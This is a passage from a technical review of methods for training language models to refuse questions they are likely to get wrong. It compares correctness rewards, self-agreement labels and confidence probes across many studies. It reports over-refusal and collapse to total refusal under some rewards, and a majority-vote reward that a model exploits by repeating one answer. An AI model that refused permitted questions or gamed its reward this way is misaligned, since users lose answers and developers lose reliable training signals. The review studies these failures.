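| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the rule for when a refusal is right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Refusals earn 1 if no answer in the group is right, and −1 otherwise. An initial training stage also uses a reward for right answers alone on part of the data, so that the model doesn't start refusing too early. They trained on NQ and tested on three other datasets, including ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got right and wrong.

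| Method | NQ, right / wrong | TriviaQA, right / wrong | BioASQ, right / wrong | ARC-Challenge, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

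KARL kept almost all of the right answers on the unfamiliar datasets and removed many of the wrong ones. As expected, it made more mistakes than the three-valued reward, because its rule discourages refusal even if only one answer in a group is correct by luck. R-Tuning refused 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions, while the three-valued reward refused only 18%. GRPO-SE had a similar advantage over supervised training on semantic entropy labels. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve transfer to new datasets whether the labels come from self-agreement or reference answers, so FiSCoRe's better transfer is not by itself evidence for self-agreement.

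### When correctness rewards lead to total refusal

Gao and colleagues also found that the three-valued reward often led models to refuse every question. Early in training, many groups contained only refusals and wrong answers, so the refusals scored above the group's average. Once all the sampled responses were refusals, they all scored 0 and learning stopped. This did not happen in every run; the Llama model in the table still answered 46% of the NQ questions.

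A poor checker can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their 70-billion-parameter judge with a simple rule, the hallucination rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the model refused nearly everything and gave essentially no right answers. A strict rule rejects right answers with unexpected wording, so answering earns less reward than it should. Correctness rewards therefore need a good checker as well as reference answers.

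Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of such collapses. They consider rewards of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, where the ideal model answers when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They prove that training can instead drift towards total refusal if three conditions hold:

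- answering every question would lose points on average
- different questions share part of the model's decision about whether to answer
- refusing is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

The drift is harmful because the tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer questions it could get right.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, known as a KL penalty, and might expect it to prevent this. Che and colleagues show why it may not. If the model answers with probability σ(v), where v₀ is the starting value of v, the derivative of the penalty is

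σ′(v) × (v − v₀)

The gradient of the reward contains the same factor, σ′(v), which equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model approaches total refusal, the gradient that should move it back towards answering shrinks. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

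GRPO adds a further problem because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose nine of ten responses are refusals and the tenth is a wrong answer with a penalty of 4.5. The average is −0.45 and the standard deviation is 1.35, so the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −3, the same as it would get with a penalty of 1. A developer who chose λ = 4.5 to set the threshold for answering at 82% would in effect be training the model with a threshold of 50% once answers became rare.

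Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began answering again. They recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, then applying a threshold to that confidence only when people use the model.

### Training on agreement alone

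The clearest experiment with agreement as the only reward trained models on mathematics rather than refusal. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. They compared this with training on the reference answers.

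On two of three training sets, the peak performance of majority voting roughly matched that of training on reference answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast with either reward. With majority voting, performance peaked after about 400–600 steps, at roughly 75% of the reference-trained model's final performance, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was producing incoherent text and answering 1 to every problem. Its reward had jumped while its accuracy fell, as expected from the repetition exploit.

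Theory supports the same conclusion. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Adding a bonus for varied answers doesn't necessarily help. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right one among the samples, but it can't overturn a wrong majority because it preserves the answers' order of probability.

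Rewarding low entropy or high certainty can do wider damage than rewarding agreement with the majority vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed in maths training. Models trained on majority votes did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge tests, but models trained on entropy or certainty did worse. The study suggests that majority voting mainly corrupted the final answer, while the other rewards concentrated the model's probability on a small set of words.

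Wrong majority votes don't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verified rewards, and in particular whether the errors across a batch of questions have a component in common. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should partly cancel out. Refusal looks like a bad case for majority voting because "unsure" is a possible response to any question, and errors that favour it all push the model in the same direction.

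### Fixed and recomputed labels

Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the starting model and used them as the correct answers throughout training. Performance was similar to training with recomputed votes, but much more stable. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the consensus answer fixed for a model that performs video tasks, because a changing answer can reward outputs that agree but are useless, such as marking no part of the image.

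For correctness rewards, the evidence favours recomputing labels during training. Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels to the three-valued reward, so that a refusal earned 1 on any question the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The average hallucination rate was 18.9% with the labels and 18.8% without them, but the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. They also tried DPO, which trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses. With one fixed set of pairs, the hallucination rate was 51.1%. Refreshing the pairs after each round lowered it to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

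Some methods combine self-agreement with reference answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information. Its reward for refusing a question starts at 1 minus the share of right answers from an earlier version of the model, and the training program then adjusts this reward for each batch.

A developer could measure agreement once, in the starting model, and use it as a fixed refusal reward. The model being trained could then not raise its score by varying or repeating its answers. It would still learn to be sure of the starting model's consistently wrong answers, and the labels would become less accurate as the trained model's knowledge changed. An and Xu did not test this version of FiSCoRe.

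Two of the safeguards that Shafayat and colleagues tested could also be useful for training refusal. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with reference answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough for this. The other was to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities, which requires no reference answers and avoided collapse even after three passes through the data. An and Xu did roughly the opposite by removing the questions on which the model's answers agreed most. The tasks are different, but this is another reason to suspect that their filter contributed to the collapse that occurred without an accuracy reward.

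### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same model on the same refusal task with each reward, and comparisons between papers provide little evidence about which reward works better. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 61.7% of questions right after FiSCoRe training, and its published scores are consistent with a hallucination rate from about 3% to 19%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 67.9% right and 8.6% wrong with KARL. But the starting models differ, and KARL's training used NQ, whose questions are more like TriviaQA's than ParaRel's templates are. Training An and Xu's models on the same ParaRel questions with a three-valued reward would give a much fairer comparison, especially if the confidence format and the number of samples stayed the same.

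## Confidence predictors trained on each kind of label

Refusal tuning can change a model's answers as well as its refusals, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the label. Two studies avoid this problem by leaving the answers unchanged. Each trains a predictor that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the model is to be right. The system refuses when that estimate falls below a threshold.

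Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found that self-agreement labels produced predictors that worked better on unfamiliar datasets than correctness labels did. But Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, used hundreds of times as many questions and found correctness labels far better on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. In their experiments, self-agreement labels were most useful for a first stage of training, followed by a second stage on as few as 1,000 questions with reference answers.

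### What a predictor isolates

In these experiments, every arm has the same right and wrong answers, so the label can affect only how well the predictor tells them apart. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so differences in coverage can't distort it as they distorted the scores in the refusal-tuning experiments.

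The approach does not capture the effects of training a model to refuse, such as the over-refusal that followed fine-tuning on ParaRel. A label that works well for a predictor may therefore work badly for refusal tuning. The operator also has to run the predictor alongside the model, give it access to the model's internal activity, and choose the threshold.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions to state its own confidence as a percentage after each answer. The training percentage came from the number of correct answers among ten samples, so it was a correctness label despite the paper's title. The model's accuracy on 1,000 new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It fell just as far in a version trained only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so training on its own wrong answers doesn't explain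 the loss.

The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.774. A simple predictor fitted to the unchanged model on the same 2,000 questions reached 0.805 without reducing the model's accuracy. This exploratory study covered only one small model, but it illustrates why leaving the answers unchanged is useful in practice as well as in experiments.

### How semantic entropy probes work

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of several thousand numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes in four steps.

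1. The model gives its standard response to a question, and the developer stores one hidden state, either from the end of the question or from the end of the answer.
2. Ten more answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, give the question's semantic entropy.
3. A cut-off turns the entropy into a label of "high" or "low".
4. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state into a probability, learns to predict that label.

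For comparison, they trained "accuracy probes" in the same way to predict whether the standard response was right. Neither kind of probe needs extra samples after training. If the hidden state comes from the end of the question, the probe can make its prediction before the model starts to answer.

The cut-off needs no reference answers, unlike the threshold that Tjandra and colleagues later chose for refusal tuning. It splits the training questions into two groups so that the entropies in each group lie as close as possible to that group's average, measured by squared distance. If four questions had entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.47 and 2.30, the split would fall between the second and third.

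### Results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Kossen and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, without supporting passages. They tested short answers with Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and sentence-length answers with Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B. They trained each kind of probe on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers.

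In-domain, the two probes performed about equally well. Across the six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the accuracy probe's to 0.028 above it.

The out-of-domain averages come from training each probe on one dataset and testing it on the other three. The entropy probe was ahead in all six combinations, by 0.105 with Mistral 7B, 0.099 with Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 with Llama-2-7B and 0.062 with Llama-3-70B. With Llama-2-70B, it led by 0.079 at one answer length and 0.022 at the other. Most of these leads were at least three times their standard errors, though each standard error is based on only four datasets.

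Measuring semantic entropy directly, with ten samples for every test question, still worked better than either probe. The probes' advantage is cost.

Some details of the set-up could have favoured one label. Kossen and colleagues picked the layers for each probe by in-domain AUROC. For Llama-2-7B, they used the last five layers for the entropy probe and layers 18–22 for the accuracy probe. The choice of layers probably doesn't explain the difference in transfer, because the entropy probe outperformed the accuracy probe across various layers of that model. For sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B, they also removed questions with middling entropy from the entropy probe's training data. This slightly improved the entropy probe, but the same filter didn't help the accuracy probe.

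### Why entropy labels might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. One is that a model's uncertainty is a property of the model, so its hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts and an imperfect checker. As evidence, they show that in-domain probes predict whether entropy is high or low with a much higher AUROC than they predict correctness. Tjandra and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later gave a similar reason for their refusal-tuning results.

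The other explanation is that accuracy probes learn shortcuts specific to one dataset. For example, a probe might detect a subject in which the model usually does well, which wouldn't help on a dataset that doesn't cover that subject.

An experiment with Llama-2-7B suggests that entropy probes respond to more than the topic of a question. Kossen and colleagues added the supporting passage to TriviaQA questions, which raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. A probe that had learned only which topics were difficult would probably have made similar predictions with and without the passage.

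Probes can also use shortcuts to predict entropy labels. On BioASQ, the entropy probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even with the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that it was picking out yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they have so few possible answers. A model can answer "yes" to such a question ten times in a row and still be wrong. So how easily a probe can predict a label is only weak evidence of how well the label identifies errors.

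### Later tests of the probes

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took the hidden state from the end of the question and used 700 training questions from each dataset. MedicalQA contains medical exam questions rewritten to require free-form answers. The table gives in-domain AUROC averaged over the four models.

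| Dataset | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

The correctness probe won 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on TriviaQA and MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the gaps could be chance. But the probe won every comparison on two of the three datasets, which suggests that correctness labels have a real in-domain advantage with these models. One reason may be a better checker, since Phillips and colleagues used a language model to judge short answers, while Kossen and colleagues had used a string rule.

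The two probes seem to pick up partly different information. When Phillips and colleagues fed the outputs of both into another logistic regression, the combination beat either probe alone for all four models on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, it did so in only two of eight cases.

They also tested whether thresholds chosen to meet a target error rate met it on new questions. For targets between 5% and 30% of answered questions, they set each threshold on about 150 held-out questions with reference answers and measured the error rate on the test set. On TriviaQA, the actual rate missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points with the entropy probe and 6 with the correctness probe. On BioASQ, the average misses were 19 and 22 points. Some of these figures are inflated because they recorded the model's full error rate where a method answered no questions at any target. A predictor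 with a respectable AUROC can therefore still be hard to use safely.

Phillips and colleagues did not test transfer, which is the main advantage claimed for entropy labels. Other studies confirm that correctness predictors can transfer badly. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a supervised hidden-state probe fell from an AUROC of 0.87 in-domain to 0.62 out-of-domain. A probe that used the model's attention features also scored 0.87 in-domain but fell only to 0.74 out-of-domain, so the choice of input can matter as much as the label. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes transferred between sets of maths problems but not reliably from logic puzzles to maths.

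These studies did not train a predictor on entropy labels, so they can't show whether one would have done better. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a "Semantic Entropy Probe" but trains it on whether answers were correct, so its results are not evidence about entropy labels.

### EliCal and HonestyBench

Ni and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on a much larger scale. Their method, EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), trains one predictor in two stages. A revised version of the paper, *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, appeared at ICLR 2026 with the same main claims.

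The predictor consists of a linear head and LoRA modules in every linear layer of the model. The head computes a confidence score as a weighted sum of the values in the question's final hidden state. If the LoRA modules run only when the system needs a confidence score, the model's answers don't change. The predictor is much more flexible than a probe because training can change the hidden states as well as the weights applied to them.

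In stage 1, the target for each question is the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the standard response. If 18 agree, the target is 0.9. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the target, averaged over N questions:

Loss = (1/N) Σ (score − target)²

Stage 2 continues from the same weights with the same loss, but on a smaller set of questions. The target becomes the share of the 20 samples that are correct, so if the 18 matching answers are wrong and the other two are right, it drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

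For these experiments, Ni and colleagues assembled HonestyBench from ten question-answering datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), ParaRel, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) supply 567,647 training questions and 37,904 in-domain test questions. Like HotpotQA, 2Wiki requires combining several facts. The other five datasets (SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA) supply 32,805 out-of-domain test questions. The models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model, the benchmark includes a standard response and 20 sampled responses to every question. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged agreement and correctness.

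### Results at different annotation budgets

The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, for each label and number of reference answers. Each cell lists the in-domain score, then the out-of-domain score. Both arms that use self-agreement trained on all 567,647 questions in stage 1. The first row gives results for agreement measured directly from 20 samples per test question.

| Method | Reference answers | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
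|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at test time | 0 | 73.6 / 70.2 | 73.9 / 71.2 | 77.4 / 77.5 |
| Self-agreement only | 0 | 71.2 / 69.7 | 71.4 / 69.1 | 72.0 / 74.9 |
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 73.4 / 77.3 | 74.5 / 76.3 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| Both in sequence | 1,000 | 84.4 / 84.5 | 83.3 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 79.5 |
| Correctness only | 567,647 | 86.2 / 85.8 | 85.8 / 85.1 | 83.3 / 81.5 |
| Both in sequence | 567,647 | 86.5 / 85.8 | 86.1 / 85.3 | 83.3 / 81.1 |

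The fairest comparison of the labels is between self-agreement only and correctness only on all the questions, because both use the same training questions and the same predictor. Correctness leads by 11 to 15 points in-domain and by 7 to 16 points out-of-domain.

Training first on self-agreement labels and then on labels from just 1,000 reference answers comes close to full supervision, which uses 567,647. Ni and colleagues report that it reaches about 98% of the fully supervised result. That is correct for Qwen 7B (an AUROC of 84.4 against 86.2), but the in-domain figure for Llama is 95.5%. These percentages make any method look better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 50. A more informative measure is how much of the AUROC gap between training on 1,000 reference answers alone and training on all 567,647 is closed by adding the self-agreement stage. In-domain, this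 is about 86% for Qwen 7B, 78% for Qwen 14B and 56% for Llama.

In Ni and colleagues' charts of intermediate budgets, the advantage of training on both labels shrinks as reference answers are added, and the two methods converge. A larger model also seems to benefit less from stage 1. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adding stage 1 to correctness-only training on 1,000 questions raised the in-domain score from 79.3 to 84.4, a gain of 5 points compared with 11 for Qwen 7B.

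The out-of-domain averages weight each dataset by its number of test questions, so PopQA counts for 43% of the total. With Qwen 7B, the predictor trained on 1,000 reference answers leads the one trained on self-agreement alone by 7.7 points on the published average, but by only 2.5 if all five datasets count equally. With Llama, the self-agreement predictor leads by 2.4 points on the equal-weight average. A predictor trained with no reference answers is thus roughly comparable to one trained from scratch on 1,000 of them.

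### Where agreement is a poor guide

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the in-domain results for Qwen 7B:

| Dataset | Sampling at test time | Self-agreement only | Both, 1,000 reference answers | Correctness only, all reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 86.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| NQ | 80.7 | 77.9 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 80.1 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
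| ParaRel | 62.9 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| 2Wiki | 55.4 | 54.4 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

The self-agreement predictor scores slightly below sampling on every dataset. It has learned its target well, but on ParaRel and 2Wiki the target is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Many 2Wiki questions are comparisons between two things, so a model's guesses can easily agree, as they can on yes-or-no questions. On TriviaQA, by contrast, sampling scores higher than even the predictor trained on every reference answer.

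The ParaRel result may help explain the retest by An and Xu, who used the same Qwen 7B and Llama models. On ParaRel, agreement is a much better guide for Llama (77.8) than for Qwen (62.9). This fits the retest, where correctness labels had a larger lead with Qwen.

The choice of datasets could also help explain why Ni and colleagues got a different result from Kossen and colleagues. Ni and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets, which makes it harder for a correctness predictor to rely on a shortcut that works in only one. Their out-of-domain sets also resemble the training sets, since most of both consist of free-form questions based on Wikipedia. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on a couple of thousand questions from a single dataset, where relying on a shortcut would hurt transfer more. Correctness labels may therefore transfer badly only when the training data is narrow.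 Neither study varied the number of datasets while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation is a guess.

### Transfer to MMLU

MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions are a harder test of transfer because every training question was free-form. Ni and colleagues found that training on both kinds of label beat correctness-only training on MMLU at every number of reference answers they tried, including all 567,647. They conclude that learning from a model's internal signals at scale generalises better than learning from task-specific labels alone.

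This is the best evidence in the study that self-agreement adds something that more reference answers can't. But the two labels were used in sequence, so it doesn't establish that self-agreement alone would transfer better than correctness alone. It is also slightly at odds with the original R-Tuning results, in which agreement seemed a weaker sign of knowledge on MMLU than on ParaRel, although those models were much older. A pattern learned from free-form questions may help on MMLU even if sampling answers to the MMLU questions would not.

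### How many samples stage 1 needs

Self-agreement supervision, which Ni and colleagues call inexpensive, needs little human labour but a lot of computation. Sampling 20 answers to every training question produces over 11 million answers for each model, and the 32-billion-parameter judge has to make as many comparisons.

Training a predictor on self-agreement works with fewer samples. With two samples instead of 20, the predictor's in-domain AUROC for Qwen 7B fell only from 71.2 to 70.7, and the full two-stage method stayed at 84.4. Sampling at test time fell more, from 73.6 to 68.0. Using two samples would cut the sampling to about 1.1 million answers.

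Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, explain why so few samples can work. If a model would repeat its answer 80% of the time, one extra sample can still only agree or disagree with that answer, so it is a very noisy label for a single question. But such labels average out to 80% over many similar questions, so a predictor trained on them can learn that rate. The paper's method needs as few as two answers per question and improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks.

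The saving may not carry over to refusal tuning. A confidence predictor can learn to output 0.8 from a mixture of labels of 1 and 0, but a refusal-tuned model has to learn either an answer or "I don't know" for each training question.

### What the figure of 1,000 covers

The budget of 1,000 is the number of questions, each with a reference answer. The target for each question is the share of 20 samples that match the reference, so stage 2 uses 20,000 correctness judgements. If people had to make those judgements, this would take much more human work than labelling 1,000 questions once. With a reliable judge model, only the reference answers need human work.

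Ni and colleagues also used the in-domain test set to choose which saved version of each predictor to keep. That set has 37,904 questions with reference answers, whereas a developer with only 1,000 reference answers would have to set some of them aside for this choice. Choosing on the test set probably inflates the in-domain scores a little for every trained method, including the one that supposedly uses no reference answers, but it shouldn't much affect the large gaps between methods.

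Refusing questions also requires a confidence threshold. Ni and colleagues chose the threshold for their tests of yes-or-no decisions using the reference answers for 20% of each test set. A developer would not usually have reference answers for an unfamiliar dataset.

### Correcting general overconfidence

A self-agreement predictor is overconfident when the model's answers agree with each other more often than they are right. Suppose stage 1 sorts 300 questions into three groups of 100, and checked answers from each group show how often the model is right.

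| Confidence after stage 1 | Right answers per 100 | Confidence after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.10 |

If the predictor has to give every question in a group the same score, the squared error is smallest when that score equals the group's average accuracy, so stage 2 moves the score of 0.90 towards 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer 200 questions and get 95 wrong before the correction, and answer 100 and get 30 wrong after it. Coverage would fall from 67% to 33%, and the hallucination rate from 32% to 10%.

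A few hundred checked answers are enough for this kind of correction. For Qwen 7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 in-domain and 0.24 out-of-domain after self-agreement training alone. Stage 2, with 1,000 reference answers, reduced the gap to 0.05 in-domain and 0.06 out-of-domain.

In the example, though, the order of the groups hasn't changed, so AUROC would stay the same. The developer could have got the same refusals by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. The real stage 2 raised AUROC by 13 points for Qwen 7B in-domain, so it must also have reordered some of the questions.

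It could do this by learning which types of question make agreement misleading. Suppose the first group contains 50 questions about single facts, of which the model gets 45 right, and 50 comparisons, of which it gets 25 right. If the hidden states distinguish the two types, stage 2 can leave confidence at 0.9 for the single-fact questions and lower it to 0.5 for the comparisons. A random sample of 1,000 questions from HonestyBench would include about 295 from 2Wiki and 236 from ParaRel, enough to reveal a pattern common to the questions in either dataset. AUROC also rose most on these two datasets, by 28 and 22 points.

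### Correcting one consistently wrong answer

Five of the single-fact questions in that example still have wrong answers and a confidence of 0.9. Suppose one is about a scientist's birthplace, and the model names the same wrong city in all 20 samples. Stage 1 then gives the question a target of 1. The question has a 1 in 568 chance of being among the 1,000 questions in stage 2, and if it comes from a user, it may not be in the dataset at all.

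Stage 2 can then lower its confidence only if its hidden state resembles those of errors that were checked. That might happen if the scientist is obscure and the model tends to get obscure people wrong. It's much less likely if the model makes an isolated error about someone it otherwise knows well, because the question will look like the many questions it gets right.

An inequality from Zollo and colleagues separates what unlabelled questions can fix from what they can't. Let C be the reported confidence, S the rate at which new samples agree with the answer, and Z equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

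|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

where E[· | C] is the average over all questions with confidence C. The left side is the error in the reported confidence. The first term on the right measures how well the predictor has learned agreement, and unlabelled questions can reduce it. The second measures how far agreement differs from correctness, which no number of unlabelled questions will reveal. In the top row of the table above, before stage 2, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.2.

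Every term is an average, so the left side can be zero even when individual answers are badly wrong. For example, the 50 single-fact questions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 90%, so calibration on them is perfect even though they include the five consistent errors.

Adding reference answers improves the predictor only slowly. For Qwen 7B in-domain, it gives a random wrong answer higher confidence than a random right one about 16% of the time with 1,000 reference answers and 14% of the time with 567,647. Ni and colleagues don't give separate results for questions on which all 20 samples agreed on a wrong answer, so it is unclear how many of those errors the second stage detects.

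## Over-refusal from correctness labels, and adding certainty to them

Ni and colleagues got better confidence predictors from correctness labels than from self-agreement labels, but correctness labels can cause over-refusal when used in refusal tuning. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case against them in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data and propose CRaFT, a method that selects training questions by certainty as well as correctness.

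Models trained with CRaFT scored higher than those trained on correctness labels alone in all eight tests. The gain came mainly from fewer wrong answers, though, and in seven of the tests the CRaFT models also gave fewer right answers.

### Static conflict

Static conflict arises when two questions with similar hidden states get opposite labels. Suppose a model is asked where two minor painters were born and guesses the nearest large city each time. Only the first guess happens to match the reference answer, so the first question is labeled "answer" and the second "refuse". Because their hidden states are similar, training on one question partly undoes training on the other. If most of the training labels are refusals, the model may refuse all such questions, as LLaMA-7B seemed to after R-Tuning on MMLU.

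To measure this, Zhu and colleagues took each question marked for refusal and found the question in the "answer" group with the most similar final-layer hidden state. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, was above 0.97. Conflicts were common with correctness labels and much rarer when the selection also used certainty.

Their mathematical explanation is that a small change in the hidden state can abruptly change the probability of the right answer, while entropy changes smoothly. This isn't quite right, because both change smoothly. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. In a multiple-choice question, the final hidden state determines the probability of each letter, so two questions with the same state must have the same entropy. Correctness also depends on which letter the dataset records as the answer. If the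 model gives B a probability of 0.6 on both questions, and the recorded answers are B and C, the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second.

Self-agreement labels therefore largely avoid static conflict. This fits the finding by Kossen and colleagues that hidden states predict entropy better than they predict correctness. Some conflict remains, because any threshold gives different labels to questions with nearly the same entropy on either side of it, and an entropy estimated from ten samples is noisy.

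### Dynamic conflict

Dynamic conflict occurs when labels go out of date during training. For example, fine-tuning can make the model able to answer a question marked for refusal. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then measured its correctness again on the whole training set. Of the 5,175 questions on which correctness had been below 0.5, it rose on 3,571, or 69%. In the same test on TriviaQA, it rose on 12%.

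The MMLU figure overstates the problem because it counts any increase in correctness (the probability that the model gives to the right letter), even from 0.10 to 0.11. This probability will shift slightly on almost every question. It rose on only 13% of the 8,867 questions where it started at 0.5 or above. If low probabilities mostly rise and high ones mostly don't, the training may simply have made the model's probabilities less extreme.

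Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) give a better indication of the scale in their paper on *UAlign*, a reinforcement learning method that also uses both signals. They sampled Llama-3-8B's answers to 9,960 TriviaQA questions before and after training. The number of questions the model answered correctly less than half the time fell from 4,190 to 3,744. If every question below that threshold had been labelled for refusal before training, about 11% of the refusal labels would have gone out of date, net of any questions that moved the other way.

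Self-agreement labels go out of date in the same way.

### How CRaFT selects its training questions

The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer measures correctness and certainty for every training question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right letter, and certainty is the negative entropy over the four letters. For open questions, the model gives ten answers at a temperature of 1.0. Correctness is then the share that exactly match the reference, and certainty is the average similarity between the embeddings of the ten answers.
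2. A copy of the model goes through the rehearsal training described above, on questions where correctness and certainty are both very high. The developer then measures correctness again.
3. Questions above a correctness threshold become candidates for answering. Those below it become candidates for refusal, unless correctness improved in the rehearsal, in which case the developer drops them.
4. From the first group, the developer keeps the questions with the highest certainty, and from the second, those with the lowest.
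5. The original model trains on the reference answers to the first set and on "I don't know" for the second.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly right** | Keep with the reference answer | Drop |
| **Mostly wrong** | Drop | Train to refuse |

The semantic entropy recipe trains the model to repeat its consistently wrong answers. CRaFT leaves those answers out of training, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse the questions.

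It is unclear which questions were kept for refusal. The printed algorithm keeps a question only if its correctness fell in the rehearsal, but that would exclude every open question the model got wrong ten times out of ten, since its score couldn't fall. According to a figure caption, only questions whose correctness rose are excluded, which seems more likely. It is also unclear how the training set was built. The published counts leave at most 1,604 MMLU questions for LLaMA3 to refuse, but the stated set of 5,000, with four refusals to each answer, needs 4,000.

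The correctness-only baseline also used 80% refusals in training, which could make a model too cautious whatever the label. With a threshold of 0.5, correctness alone would mark 37% of the MMLU questions and 48% of the TriviaQA questions for refusal with LLaMA3.

### The helpfulness score and the results

Zhu and colleagues compare methods by their Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

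THS = right − wrong × (right₀ / wrong₀)

where right and wrong are shares of all questions, and right₀ and wrong₀ are the shares before training. Refusing at random scores zero. In the 100-question example used earlier, the moderate model scores 27.5 and the very cautious one 15. The cost of an error depends on the starting model. For LLaMA3, one wrong answer cancels about two right ones on MMLU and four on ARC-Challenge, but only two-thirds of one on NQ.

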